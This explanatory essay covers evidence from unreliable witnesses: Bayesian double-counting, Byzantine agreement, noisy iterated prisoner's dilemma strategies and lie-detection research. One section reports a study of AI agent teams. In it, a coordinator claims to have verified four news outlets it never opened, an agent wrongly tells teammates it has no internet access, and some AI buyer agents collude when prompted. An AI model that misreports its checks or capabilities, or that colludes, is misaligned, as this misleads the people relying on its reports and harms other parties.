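Even when witnesses are independent, the second one is often worth less than the first. It depends on what you want to find out. In the earlier example, a failed delivery that you saw yourself favored B being a careless partner over an ordinary one by 4 to 1, and A's report of a failure favored it by 2.6 to 1. If a second independent witness of the same quality confirms the failure, the combined ratio is

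(0.4 × 0.95² + 0.6 × 0.08²) / (0.1 × 0.95² + 0.9 × 0.08²) = 3.8

The second report multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. If you gave it the same weight as the first, you would get 6.6, which is more than you would get from seeing the failure yourself.

Schum and Martin found that people make this mistake. They gave 20 students written testimony from 12 invented criminal cases and asked in three ways how strongly it pointed to guilt or innocence. The students judged each case as a whole, then each main witness separately, and finally each step of the reasoning. For a single step, a student might estimate how likely a witness was to place the defendant at the scene if the defendant was guilty and had been there. Each student made 332 of these step-by-step judgments, which the researchers combined by formula.

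In four places, two witnesses of about equal credibility reported the same event. In another four, the second witness reported a different event that the first report had already made likely, such as finding the defendant's coat where the first witness had seen the defendant. The table shows how much weight the second witness received relative to the first.

| Second witness | Judged as a whole | Calculated from the steps |
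|---|---|---|
| Reports the same event | 0.84 to 1.16 | 0.17 to 0.66 |
| Reports a closely related event | 0.78 to 1.11 | 0.19 to 0.27 |

Students counted the second witness about as heavily as the first when they judged each witness as a whole. They stopped double-counting when they considered each step, even though nobody had told them how much to discount the second witness. The formula alone didn't cause the change, because it would have given the second witness full weight if the students' estimates had implied that.

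The steps also helped when witnesses contradicted each other. In 57 of 120 judgments, students gave the second witness's conflicting testimony no weight or treated it as support for the first witness, but their answers about the individual steps implied that it should count against the first.

Schum and Martin acknowledge that there is no correct weight to compare these judgments with, so the experiment shows that the students became more consistent, not that they arrived at the right discount. Answering 332 questions would also probably be impractical for a jury. An easier precaution is to ask, before you count a second witness, what you would still doubt if the first one were right.

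### Liars who tell different people different things

So far, everyone has heard the same reports, but a clerk could tell you that a seal was broken and tell your business partner that it was intact. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how honest participants can reach agreement when others may send them conflicting reports. They were designing reliable computers, in which a broken part may send different values to different processors, and they described the problem using generals camped around an enemy city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order he sent.

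If messages are unsigned, three generals can't cope with even one traitor. Consider what the first lieutenant hears in two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "He told me to retreat."
- The commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully tells the first, "He told me to retreat."

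The first lieutenant can't tell these two situations apart. He must attack in the first, because a loyal commander ordered it, so he must also attack in the second. By the same argument, the second lieutenant must retreat whenever the commander tells him to. In the second situation, then, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about this kind of problem are often wrong, but a rigorous proof confirms this one.

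In general, reaching agreement despite f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f participants and so reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible.

Four generals can handle one traitor if each lieutenant tells the others what order he received and then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, and these two reports outvote the traitor's. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hear the same set of orders, so they make the same choice. With two traitors among seven generals, the lieutenants must also relay the reports they receive from each other, and the number of messages rises from 9 to 156.

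Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement. The treacherous lieutenant can no longer invent a retreat order because he can't forge the commander's signature. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and see that he is the traitor. Three generals can then reach agreement despite one traitor, and larger groups can do so with any number of traitors.

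The proof allows a "traitor" to do anything, so it may be a liar, a confused clerk or a faulty circuit. You therefore don't need to know what causes the errors, but you do need a limit on how many participants can fail. That limit is hard to trust when some participants are copies of each other. If three computers run the same program, a fault in it may make all three fail together, and you would need ten participants to tolerate that.

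Agents can also agree on a value that is wrong. Lamport and colleagues point out that their solution ensures only that every working processor uses the same value. If a radar is broken, the processors may all use the same meaningless reading, and the remedy is to have several radars. Signatures don't guarantee truth either. If D brings you a note that A has signed, you know that D hasn't misquoted A, so the likelihood ratio of the accusation against B goes back up from 6.1 to 11.9. It goes no higher because A may still be mistaken or lying.

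### AI agents that take each other's word

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies what AI agents do with reports from agents that work for someone else. It draws on more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents using Claude, GPT and Grok models, in 488 scenarios that include legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own documents and tools, and had to send messages to learn what the others had.

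The researchers found no case where an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In one run, a coordinator asked other agents to find a fact online, and they replied with quotations from news sites. The coordinator then filed the answer with the comment "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", but it had relied on the agents' reports without opening any of the four. The answer was correct and the quotations were real, but the coordinator would still have counted four outlets if one agent had invented two of the quotations.

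Honest mistakes can spread in the same way. In another scenario, the team needed the result of the 2026 World Cup final, and only one agent could reach the internet. Its built-in browsing tool failed, so it told the others it had no access. It never tried the command line, which would have worked. In a different run, an agent in the same position did try it and reported that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0. In a team where nobody had access, two agents congratulated each other on "two independent checks, same conclusion". They were right that they had no access, but the researchers note that the same kind of exchange stops a team from trying again when a member is wrong about its abilities.

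Noticing a contradiction wasn't always enough either. An agent running an escrow service saw that the buyer and seller had given different tracking numbers for a parcel. It refused to pay the seller but accepted the seller's false claim that the delivery address matched the order, so it held the buyer's $428 when it should have refunded the money.

Some agents colluded, which is the hardest case for any method based on agreement. When their prompts suggested it, certain models acting as buyers colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. No buyers colluded without such a prompt. Because collusion depended more on the model than on the market, a team of copies of one model may be either entirely safe from it or entirely exposed to it.

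Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the system itself runs checks. I think this is too strong as a general rule, because an unreliable member does no harm if nothing depends on its reports. The researchers relied partly on automated labels, which may have missed some checks, and they make no claim about how often each failure occurs. In many scenarios, an agent couldn't have read the original document because it was private to another agent, but the agent could have asked for more detail or consulted someone else.

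The system had forced the checks that did happen, for example with an automatic comparison that rejected a result when the numbers didn't match. The researchers also recommend adding a field to messages that states where each piece of information came from. One agent in a legal scenario provided this information without being told to, listing in its memo which materials it had received from which colleague. A reader could then see that two documents had come through the same agent and take that into account when weighing them.

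## Accident or intention in repeated dealings

Suppose you wait at the depot yourself this time, so no witness can lie to you, and you see that B's truck doesn't come. You still don't know whether B held the goods back or sent the truck to the wrong place by mistake. This matters if you and B trade every week, because punishing an accident may start a feud with a good partner, while excusing a deliberate failure may lead B to repeat it.

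Game theorists study this problem with the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (here, keep their side of the deal) or defect. The usual payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

In a single round, you earn more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, two players who keep cooperating each earn 3 points a round, instead of the 1 point they would each earn if both kept defecting. The best-known strategy for this is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which moves never went wrong by accident.

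### How one slip starts a feud

You and B both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating. In round 2, B means to cooperate but defects by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| B | Cooperate | Defect (slip) | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

You retaliate in round 3 for what B did in round 2, B retaliates in round 4 for what you did in round 3, and so on. Each of you alternates between earning 5 and 0, an average of 2.5 per round, until one of you makes another mistake.

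The next slip is as likely to make things worse as better. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, you both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, you both defect from then on. A slip during mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run, you spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, half of them alternating and a quarter in mutual defection:

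average = ¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

*Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kim, Choi and Baek, 2021) gives the same shares for an arbitrarily small error rate. Rarer slips make each phase last longer but don't change the shares. Two players who tossed coins would also earn 2.25.

A real game may end before the average falls that far. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau (2006) report that tit-for-tat still came first when Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperceiving a move. In a rerun of the second tournament with a 10% chance, it came sixth out of 21.

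### When the players remember different histories

In the example, B defected in round 2 without meaning to, and you both know that it defected. This is an action error. Suppose instead that B delivers on time but your clerk records the delivery as missing. You think B defected and retaliate, which B sees as an unprovoked attack. Each of you now remembers the other defecting first, and neither knows that the other remembers it differently.

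Two tit-for-tat players get into the same feud after either kind of error. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, point out that the two errors give different payoffs in the round where they happen, but a player's performance depends mainly on what it does afterwards. The difference between the errors matters when the players try to end the feud.

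An agent can also be mistaken about its own act. B's driver might leave the goods at the wrong depot and tell B that they arrived. This starts as an action error, but B then believes it delivered the goods correctly. Boyd and Mathew (2021) call this a perception error because the two partners disagree about what happened. They argue that such disagreements are common, since partners rarely spell out all they expect of each other and people tend to judge in their own favor. But nobody has measured how often these disagreements happen.

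### Forgiveness and contrition

*Generous tit-for-tat* always returns cooperation but lets some defections go unpunished. Call the forgiven share g. If B deliberately defects once, it gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. You retaliate in the next round with probability 1 − g, which costs B 3 points. A deliberate defection therefore pays if

2 > 3(1 − g), or g > 1/3

Constant defection would be worthwhile only if g were above one half, so one third is the stricter limit. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) also uses one third, so its generous player retaliates against two-thirds of defections. If you and B both play this way, a slip leads to two retaliations on average before you both cooperate again.

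Generosity works after both kinds of error because you don't need to know what caused the defection. For the same reason, you forgive deliberate defections as often as accidents.

*Contrite tit-for-tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed, keeps track of who is in the wrong. Both players start in *good standing*. You keep or regain it by cooperating, and you can also keep it while defecting against a player in bad standing. Any other defection puts you in bad standing. The strategy is to defect only when you are in good standing and the other player isn't.

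| Round | You | B | In bad standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Defect (slip) | B |
| 2 | Defect, as punishment | Cooperate, accepting it | Nobody |
| 3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Nobody |

You each earn 5 points over the first two rounds instead of 6, and neither of you retaliates further. B would lose a point by defecting on purpose and then pretending to be sorry, because the defection brings 2 extra points and the punishment takes away 3. You therefore don't have to decide whether the first defection was an accident, as long as B accepts the punishment.

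After a perception error, the same rule fails. In the next table, B cooperates in round 1 but you believe it defected.

| Round | You | B | What you think afterwards | What B thinks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | B is in bad standing | We are both in good standing |
| 2 | Defect | Cooperate | B has made up for it | You defected without cause |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect | B defected without cause | You have made up for it |
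| 4 | Defect | Cooperate | B has made up for it | You defected without cause |

This leads to the same feud as tit-for-tat, because each of you accepts punishment for your own wrongs but neither of you believes you have done anything wrong. Boerlijst and colleagues found that contrite tit-for-tat does very well in a population of such players when the only errors are action errors, but can't persist when there are also perception errors.

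A third strategy, *Pavlov*, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and otherwise defects. After a slip, two Pavlov players both defect once and then cooperate again. After a misperception, they need one more round. Pavlov is weak against a player who always defects, because it cooperates with them every second round. At these payoffs, the defector alternates between earning 5 and 1, an average of 3, the same as it would earn by cooperating.

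*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared the three approaches under action errors, using tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theory. Pavlov was not robust. The generous version was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Once the others had adapted, the contrite version did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

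How well contrition works depends on the other players, probably because it repairs only your own slips. If you slip against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, you accept one retaliation and the feud ends. If the other player slips, you punish it, it retaliates, and the feud continues. Wu and Axelrod's ranking also doesn't carry over to perception errors, where contrition fails. Boerlijst and colleagues propose *prudent Pavlov* for those errors, a variant with simpler rules of standing that withstands both slips and perception errors.

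### Is a broken pattern an accident?

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program that, unlike these strategies, tries to work out whether a particular defection was deliberate. Au and Nau took the idea from a story about the First World War, in which shells landed during an informal truce between British and German infantry. A German soldier shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. The British believed him because the German infantry had behaved until then as if it wanted peace.

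A program can compare an act with past behavior in the same way, even without an apology. Let ε be the chance that noise reverses a move, and q the chance that the other player means to break its usual pattern. If you see it break the pattern once, then by Bayes' rule

probability of an accident = ε(1 − q) / [ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q]

With noise in 10% of moves, the result depends heavily on how predictable the player is.

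| How often the player means to break its pattern | Probability that a single break was an accident |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 31% |

A steady partner therefore deserves the benefit of the doubt more than an erratic one. You can learn more by waiting, because a lasting change of behavior will show up again in the next round, while an accident probably won't. If the odds after one break are 10 to 1 in favor of an accident, a second break in a row makes them about even, and a third makes them about 10 to 1 in favor of a real change.

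Au and Nau call their method *symbolic noise detection*. Their program, the Derived Belief Strategy, applies it as follows:

1. It sorts rounds into four situations, according to what both players did in the previous round. At first, it assumes that the other player uses tit-for-tat.
2. If the other player makes the same move three times running in one situation, the program adopts a firm rule, such as "after we both cooperate, it cooperates".
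3. When a move breaks a firm rule, the program keeps the rule and counts one violation. If the player follows the rule the next time the situation comes up, the count goes back to zero.
4. If the count rises above a threshold, which was four in the best version, the program concludes that the player has changed. It starts learning new rules and uses the old ones only until a new rule contradicts them or they fail too often.
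5. Where it has no rule, it estimates how likely the player is to cooperate from past rounds, giving more weight to recent ones.
6. It then looks 60 rounds ahead and chooses the move with the highest expected total score, assuming that the other player's behavior stays the same.

The averages in step 5 may not be enough to deal with slips. One odd move has little effect on a long average, but an average that adapts quickly depends mostly on the last few rounds, and slips often come close together. If noise affects 10% of a player's moves, a 200-round game has an 84% chance of containing slips in two consecutive rounds and a 16% chance of slips in three in a row.

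### A worked example

Au, Kraus and Nau illustrate the idea in *Symbolic Noise Detection in the Noisy Iterated Chicken Game* with two tit-for-tat players and a simplified filter. If a move breaks the other player's pattern, the filter changes it back to the expected move before passing it to your strategy. In the table, C means cooperate, D means defect and an asterisk marks a slip. You don't know when your own moves have gone wrong.

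| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, when you have no filter | C | C | C | D* | C | D | C | D | D | D |
| You, without a filter | C | C | C | C | D | C | D | D* | D | D |
| B, when you have a filter | C | C | C | D* | C | C | C | C | D | C |
| You, with a filter | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D* | C | C |

Without the filter, B's slip in round 4 starts an alternating feud, and your slip in round 8 turns it into mutual defection. With the filter, you ignore B's slip, and you also ignore B's retaliation in round 9 for yours. B meant to retaliate, so you are wrong to treat it as an accident, but the mistake prevents a feud.

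With the payoffs used here, the filter raises your score from 22 points to 26 and B's from 22 to 31. B gains more because you forgive and B doesn't.

If B had really switched to constant defection in round 4, the full program would have kept cooperating for about three more rounds. By then, it would have a new rule that B defects even after you cooperate, which contradicts the assumption that B plays tit-for-tat. You lose 1 point for each round of waiting, because you get 0 instead of 1. Needless mutual defection loses you 2 points a round for as long as it lasts, and in Au and Nau's experience, cooperation is hard to restore once it starts.

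### The 2005 tournament

Au and Nau entered nine versions of the program in a 2005 competition that marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work. In the noisy event, 165 programs played each other in games of 200 rounds, and noise reversed 10% of moves. The programs received no signal when noise changed their own moves, so contrition helped little.

| Rank | Program | Average score per game |
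|---|---|---|
| 1 | BWIN, the leader of a team | 433.8 |
| 2 | IMM01, the leader of another team | 414.1 |
| 3 | Best version of Au and Nau's program | 408.0 |
| 30 | Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row | 388.4 |
| 33 | Tit-for-tat | 388.2 |

Constant mutual cooperation without noise would have earned 600. One reason for the low scores is that three people each entered a team of 20 programs, made up of a leader and 19 programs designed to raise its score. Those 57 programs cooperated while their leader defected against them, and they defected against everyone else. The average score across BWIN's whole team was 379.9. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs.

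The winning team, entered by Rogers and colleagues, avoided having to interpret single moves. Its programs opened each game with a prearranged sequence of moves and used error-correcting codes to recognize one another despite the noise. Once a program had recognized a teammate, that teammate's accidental defections made no difference.

Against programs outside the three teams, Au and Nau's best version achieved mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds, about as often as tit-for-two-tats (55%) and more often than tit-for-tat (33%). The other player exploited its cooperation in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for each of the other two.

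All nine versions finished in the top 25, and seven in the top ten, so the success did not depend on one lucky choice of settings. Au and Nau had also entered a program that learned the other player's behavior but did not detect noise. It came around 30th in three of the five runs and around 70th in the other two. This suggests that noise detection helped, but the program also had its own rule for forgiving, so the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

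Strategies have improved since then. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) describes strategies trained by computer against more than 170 opponents. These and one human-designed strategy performed best in tournaments with noise.

### Games where behavior is less predictable

Au, Kraus and Nau tested the simplified filter in two other games. In Chicken, the worst result for both players is that neither gives way, as when two drivers head straight for each other. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to go out together but prefer different events. The researchers ran programs that 37 students had written for each game, with and without the filter, in games of 300 rounds with 10% noise.

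| Average per game | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Moves altered by noise | 30 | 30 |
| Moves the filter changed back correctly | 18 | 16 |
| Intended moves it changed by mistake | 7 | 11 |
| Share of corrections that were right | 71% | 59% |

The filter predicted moves with 96% accuracy in Chicken and 93% in the Battle of the Sexes. Its corrections were less reliable because it corrects a move only when the move differs from its prediction, and many such moves are intentional. Where the filter made a prediction, players intended a different move about 4% of the time in Chicken and 7% in the Battle of the Sexes. With those rates and 10% noise, the formula for a single break gives the 71% and 59% in the table.

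Au and colleagues attribute the difference to the payoffs. In Chicken, a player whose opponent keeps defecting gets 3 points for giving way and none for resisting, and so settles into giving way. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player who resists loses only 1 point, and weaker players kept changing their moves to try to get a fair share.

On average, the filter raised scores by less than 1% of the maximum in both games, and some of the Battle of the Sexes programs did worse with it. The full method might have done better, because this filter doesn't wait to check whether a surprise happens again.

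### How to exploit the waiting period

Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time but occasionally defects for no reason. Each defection gains it 2 points and takes 3 from you. It then goes back to cooperating, which resets your count of violations to zero, so the count never reaches the threshold. Like an adviser who builds trust before betraying it, the hypocrite exploits its good record, but it can do so repeatedly because you never conclude that it has cheated you.

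You could also catch a greedy hypocrite by keeping a total that never resets. Over 200 rounds in which B ought to cooperate, 10% noise should produce about 20 defections. If B also defects on purpose in one round out of ten, you would expect about 36, and an honest partner would reach that number less than one time in a thousand. You would then know that B had been cheating, though not in which rounds. But if B cheats in only one round out of fifty, you would expect about 23 defections, which could easily be bad luck. The total therefore limits how much B can cheat but doesn't prevent all cheating. You also need to know how common accidents are, and B has good reason to exaggerate their frequency.

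If B defects by accident, it can tell you so and apologize, but a hypocrite can send the same apology. Au and Nau therefore believe that no system of messages can reliably show which moves were accidents as long as the players don't fully trust each other. Accepting punishment is more convincing than apologizing because B loses something by it, but B will accept punishment only if it knows the accident happened.

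### Asking a third party

Boyd and Mathew propose a strategy for handling perception errors, *arbitration tit-for-tat*, in which you call in a third party if you think B has defected without cause. If the arbitrator agrees with you, B loses its good standing, you punish B once, and B accepts it. If the arbitrator decides that B cooperated, you lose your good standing for making a false accusation and accept one punishment from B. Either way, you and B agree on who is in the wrong, so you can go back to cooperating even if the ruling was mistaken.

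The arbitrator must still be right often enough to make the call worthwhile. Say cooperation costs the player c and gives the partner b, and the arbitrator is right with probability a. After a correct ruling in your favor, you receive b in the next round and pay nothing. After a wrong one, you pay c and receive nothing. If you let the matter go, you both cooperate and you earn b − c. When errors are rare, calling the arbitrator is therefore better if

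ab − (1 − a)c > b − c, or a > b / (b + c)

If the benefit of cooperating is three times the sacrifice, the arbitrator has to be right more than 75% of the time. When errors are common, the main difficulty is deterring deliberate defectors. In the cases Boyd and Mathew studied, this took about 80% accuracy, and 90% accuracy was enough even when half of all attempts to cooperate failed. Tossing a coin wouldn't work, because B would then be as likely to escape punishment after defecting as after cooperating.

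The arbitrator's ruling is also a report, and the arbitrator may misperceive or lie. Boyd and Mathew show that the strategy can tolerate some bias, but they assume that community members watch one another closely enough to judge, as in the villages they describe. Two companies with a confidential contract may have no such witnesses.

### When everyone keeps a private list

In a larger community, people also judge you by how you treat others. They help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one, which researchers call *indirect reciprocity*. The community needs a rule for judging refusals, because refusing to help a cheat shouldn't count against you. Earlier research found eight such rules, known as the "leading eight", that can sustain cooperation as long as everyone agrees on each person's reputation.

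One misperception can destroy that agreement. If D wrongly believes B has cheated, D will refuse to deal with B and think this is justified. Everyone else believes B is honest, so they think worse of D for mistreating B. When they refuse to deal with D, D thinks worse of them. The disagreement has spread from one person to the whole community, even though nobody has lied and everyone has followed the same rule.

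In 2018, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied populations in which each member kept a private list of reputations and sometimes misperceived what others did. Most of the leading eight were no longer stable. Even when one became established, cooperation could fall considerably if errors were common.

Later researchers have found partial solutions. In 2019, Arunas Radzvilavicius and colleagues considered observers who judge an act from the actor's point of view. Such observers would ask whether D thought B had cheated, and would not blame D for an honest mistake. This tended to increase cooperation, but observers would have to know what D believed, and D could claim to have thought badly of anyone it wanted to cheat. In 2023, Laura Schmid and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with scores, so that one misperceived act lowers a person's score without necessarily turning a good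 partner into a bad one. They identified four rules that can then sustain cooperation when information is private and unreliable.

### How people respond to noisy payoffs

In *Noisy Payoffs in an Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Evans and Sesmero (2022) tested what people do when they can't see the other player's move. Eighty participants played in pairs, and after each round there was a 90% chance of another. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 13. For 36 of the participants, the experimenters added a random amount between −24 and +24 to each player's payoff.

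A cooperator who received more than 37 points knew that the other player had cooperated, and one who received less than 24 knew that the other had defected. Payoffs in between were equally likely after either move, so they gave no information. Players also learned whether the other player's payoff was above or below a level they had chosen beforehand, which gave them a weak clue.

Cooperation averaged 68% without noise and 40% with it. The two groups started out about the same, at 57% and 61% in the first round, so the difference developed as people gained experience. In the last three games, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat without noise and constant defection with noise.

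When the payoff was ambiguous, participants misjudged the other player's move 33% of the time. This doesn't mean that they reasoned badly, because someone who thought both moves equally likely and made the best use of the clue would be wrong 37.5% of the time. Participants could do slightly better because they also remembered earlier rounds. Their mistakes were harder to excuse when the payoff showed which move the other player had made, yet they still misjudged it 8% of the time.

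Noisy payoffs made people only slightly more forgiving. Evans and Sesmero point out that cooperation after a perceived defection made up 8.3% of decisions with noise and 4.4% without. But participants with noisy payoffs also perceived many more defections. They forgave 15% of these, compared with 14% without noise. Noise had a larger effect on how participants treated a partner who seemed to have cooperated. They cooperated in return 64% of the time, compared with 91% without noise. Some may have doubted that the partner had cooperated, and others may have hoped that their own defection would look like bad luck.

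The experiment had only seven sessions, and the noisy game was more complicated because players had to choose the levels for their clue. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette found in 2019 that imperfect private information caused no significant drop in cooperation. Their players received a good or bad signal about the other's move and knew how accurate it was. Evans and Sesmero's participants had to work out for themselves what a payoff meant. People may cope better with uncertainty about a partner's conduct when they know how often their information is wrong.

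## How well people and AI agents tell good advice from bad

To judge how well someone tells good advice from bad, you need to measure both how often they fall for bad advice and how often they accept good advice. Someone who ignores all advice would get a perfect score on the first measure. For example, if you keep a list of deliveries and reject every correction your colleagues suggest, nobody can talk you into a false entry, but your own mistakes stay on the list.

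### Separating judgment from caution

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, combines the share of right advice that a listener accepts (H) with the share of wrong advice that they accept (F).

The theory assumes that each piece of advice leaves the listener with some degree of conviction that it is right, and that they accept it if the conviction is above a threshold. Conviction varies from case to case along a bell curve. Right and wrong advice have curves of the same width, but the curve for right advice has a higher average. Two quantities then describe the listener:

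sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means the listener accepts advice readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to accept it.

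If you accept 85% of right corrections and 25% of wrong ones, the z values are 1.04 and −0.67. Your d′ is then 1.71 and your c is −0.18.

| Listener | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 85% | 25% | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| A more cautious colleague | 53% | 5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1.3 |
| Gullible | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.3 |

The cautious colleague accepts wrong advice a fifth as often as you do, but is no better at telling it from good advice. They need to be more convinced before they accept any advice, so they also reject nearly half of the corrections that are right.

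How cautious you should be depends on how much of the advice is good. If a share p of corrections is right, and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the best threshold is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

With your d′ of 1.71, this gives the following.

| Share of corrections that are right | Best c | Right ones you accept | Wrong ones you accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 33% | 2% |
| 50% | 0 | 80% | 20% |
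| 90% | −1.28 | 98% | 67% |

In the last row, you accept two-thirds of the wrong corrections and are still doing as well as you can, because wrong corrections are so rare there that catching more of them would mean rejecting a larger number of right ones.

### How well people spot lies

The largest body of evidence on people concerns lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgements* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. Most of the judges were students, and the typical statement lasted less than a minute. The review excluded studies where judges had training, used a lie detector or already knew the speaker.

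On average, people judged 61.3% of truths and 47.6% of lies correctly, for an overall accuracy of 54%. If you count believing a statement as accepting it, H is 61.3% and F is 52.4%. That gives a d′ of 0.23, in line with the mean of 0.24 and the median of 0.22 that Bond and DePaulo calculated across samples. (They also give an effect size d of about 0.4. That figure compares accuracy with the differences between judges, so it isn't a d′.)

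A judge's verdict on whether someone is lying is very weak evidence. People label 47.6% of lies as lies, but they also label 38.7% of truths as lies, so a verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.23. In the first example, there was a 22% chance that A was lying when it reported that B had failed to deliver. If a typical judge watched A and called the report a lie, that chance would rise by only about four percentage points.

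Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy varied little between studies, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points after allowing for chance. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths, so the studies differed mostly in how suspicious people were. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people on the same recordings. People who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% to 54% for those who could hear the speaker.

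People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few reliable signs to find, and there is evidence for both. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite an analysis of 88 behaviors in which the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was a tenth of a standard deviation, leaving a 96% overlap. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a correlation of 0.59 between judging that someone is lying and having an impression that they are incompetent, so an honest witness who seems incompetent may be taken for a liar.

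People may be able to hear when a speaker is honestly mistaken. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, Swedish, American and Indian listeners all distinguished eyewitnesses' correct statements from incorrect ones better than chance, though they were biased toward judging statements correct.

### Do higher stakes or better questions help?

Critics of this research point out that people who lie in laboratory studies usually have little to gain or lose. *Police lie detection accuracy* (2009) compared 31 groups of police officers from 23 studies and found that they were significantly more accurate when the liar had a lot to gain or lose. Whelan Wright, Wagstaff and Wheatcroft showed 70 police officers and 37 other people 36 videos of people lying or telling the truth in a real situation with extremely high stakes. The officers were right 72% of the time and the others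 68%. If they were equally good at judging truths and lies, those figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.2 and 0.9. The majority verdict was right for 92% of the videos.

Bond and DePaulo considered this objection. In experiments that varied the speakers' motivation, judges were slightly better at telling motivated speakers' lies from their truths. But judges in studies with motivated speakers were no more accurate overall than judges in other studies, and motivated speakers looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Bond and DePaulo also argue that an occasional result of 70% is mostly luck, because such tests use few statements. The same concern applies to a set of 36 videos, since adding more judges doesn't add more liars. But luck can't easily explain a majority that is right 92% of the time, so those videos must have contained useful signs.

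A stronger objection is that most of the judges in these experiments couldn't ask questions. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert questioned 33 people who might have cheated and judged all of them correctly. Five other experts then conducted 89 interviews and judged 97.8% correctly. Students who only watched recordings were right 79% of the time in the first experiment and 94% in the second. Since the students had no expertise, much of their accuracy must have come from the questions the experts asked.

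Accuracy depends heavily on which questions are asked. In *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014), changing the questions moved accuracy from 32% to 73%, and some questions made federal investigators less accurate. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, 22 interviewers judged 71% of innocent suspects correctly but only 40% of guilty ones, a d′ of about 0.3. Although they had spoken to the suspects themselves, they did hardly better than students watching on a screen.

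Researchers also disagree about how much demanding questions help. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes a review by Vrij and colleagues that found 71% accuracy with such questions and 56% with standard interviews. Levine and colleagues replied that the 71% combined results from human judges, who were right 62% of the time, with results from statistical classification of the interviewees' answers, which was right 78% of the time. The questions seem to produce evidence that people fail to use.

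Verschuere and colleagues simplified lie detection by telling participants to ignore everything except how detailed a statement was. In one of their nine studies, four interviewers questioned 44 people and believed anyone whose account scored at least six out of ten for detail. The interviewers correctly judged 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, a d′ of 1.8. In two other studies, people who relied on detail alone were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who considered several signs.

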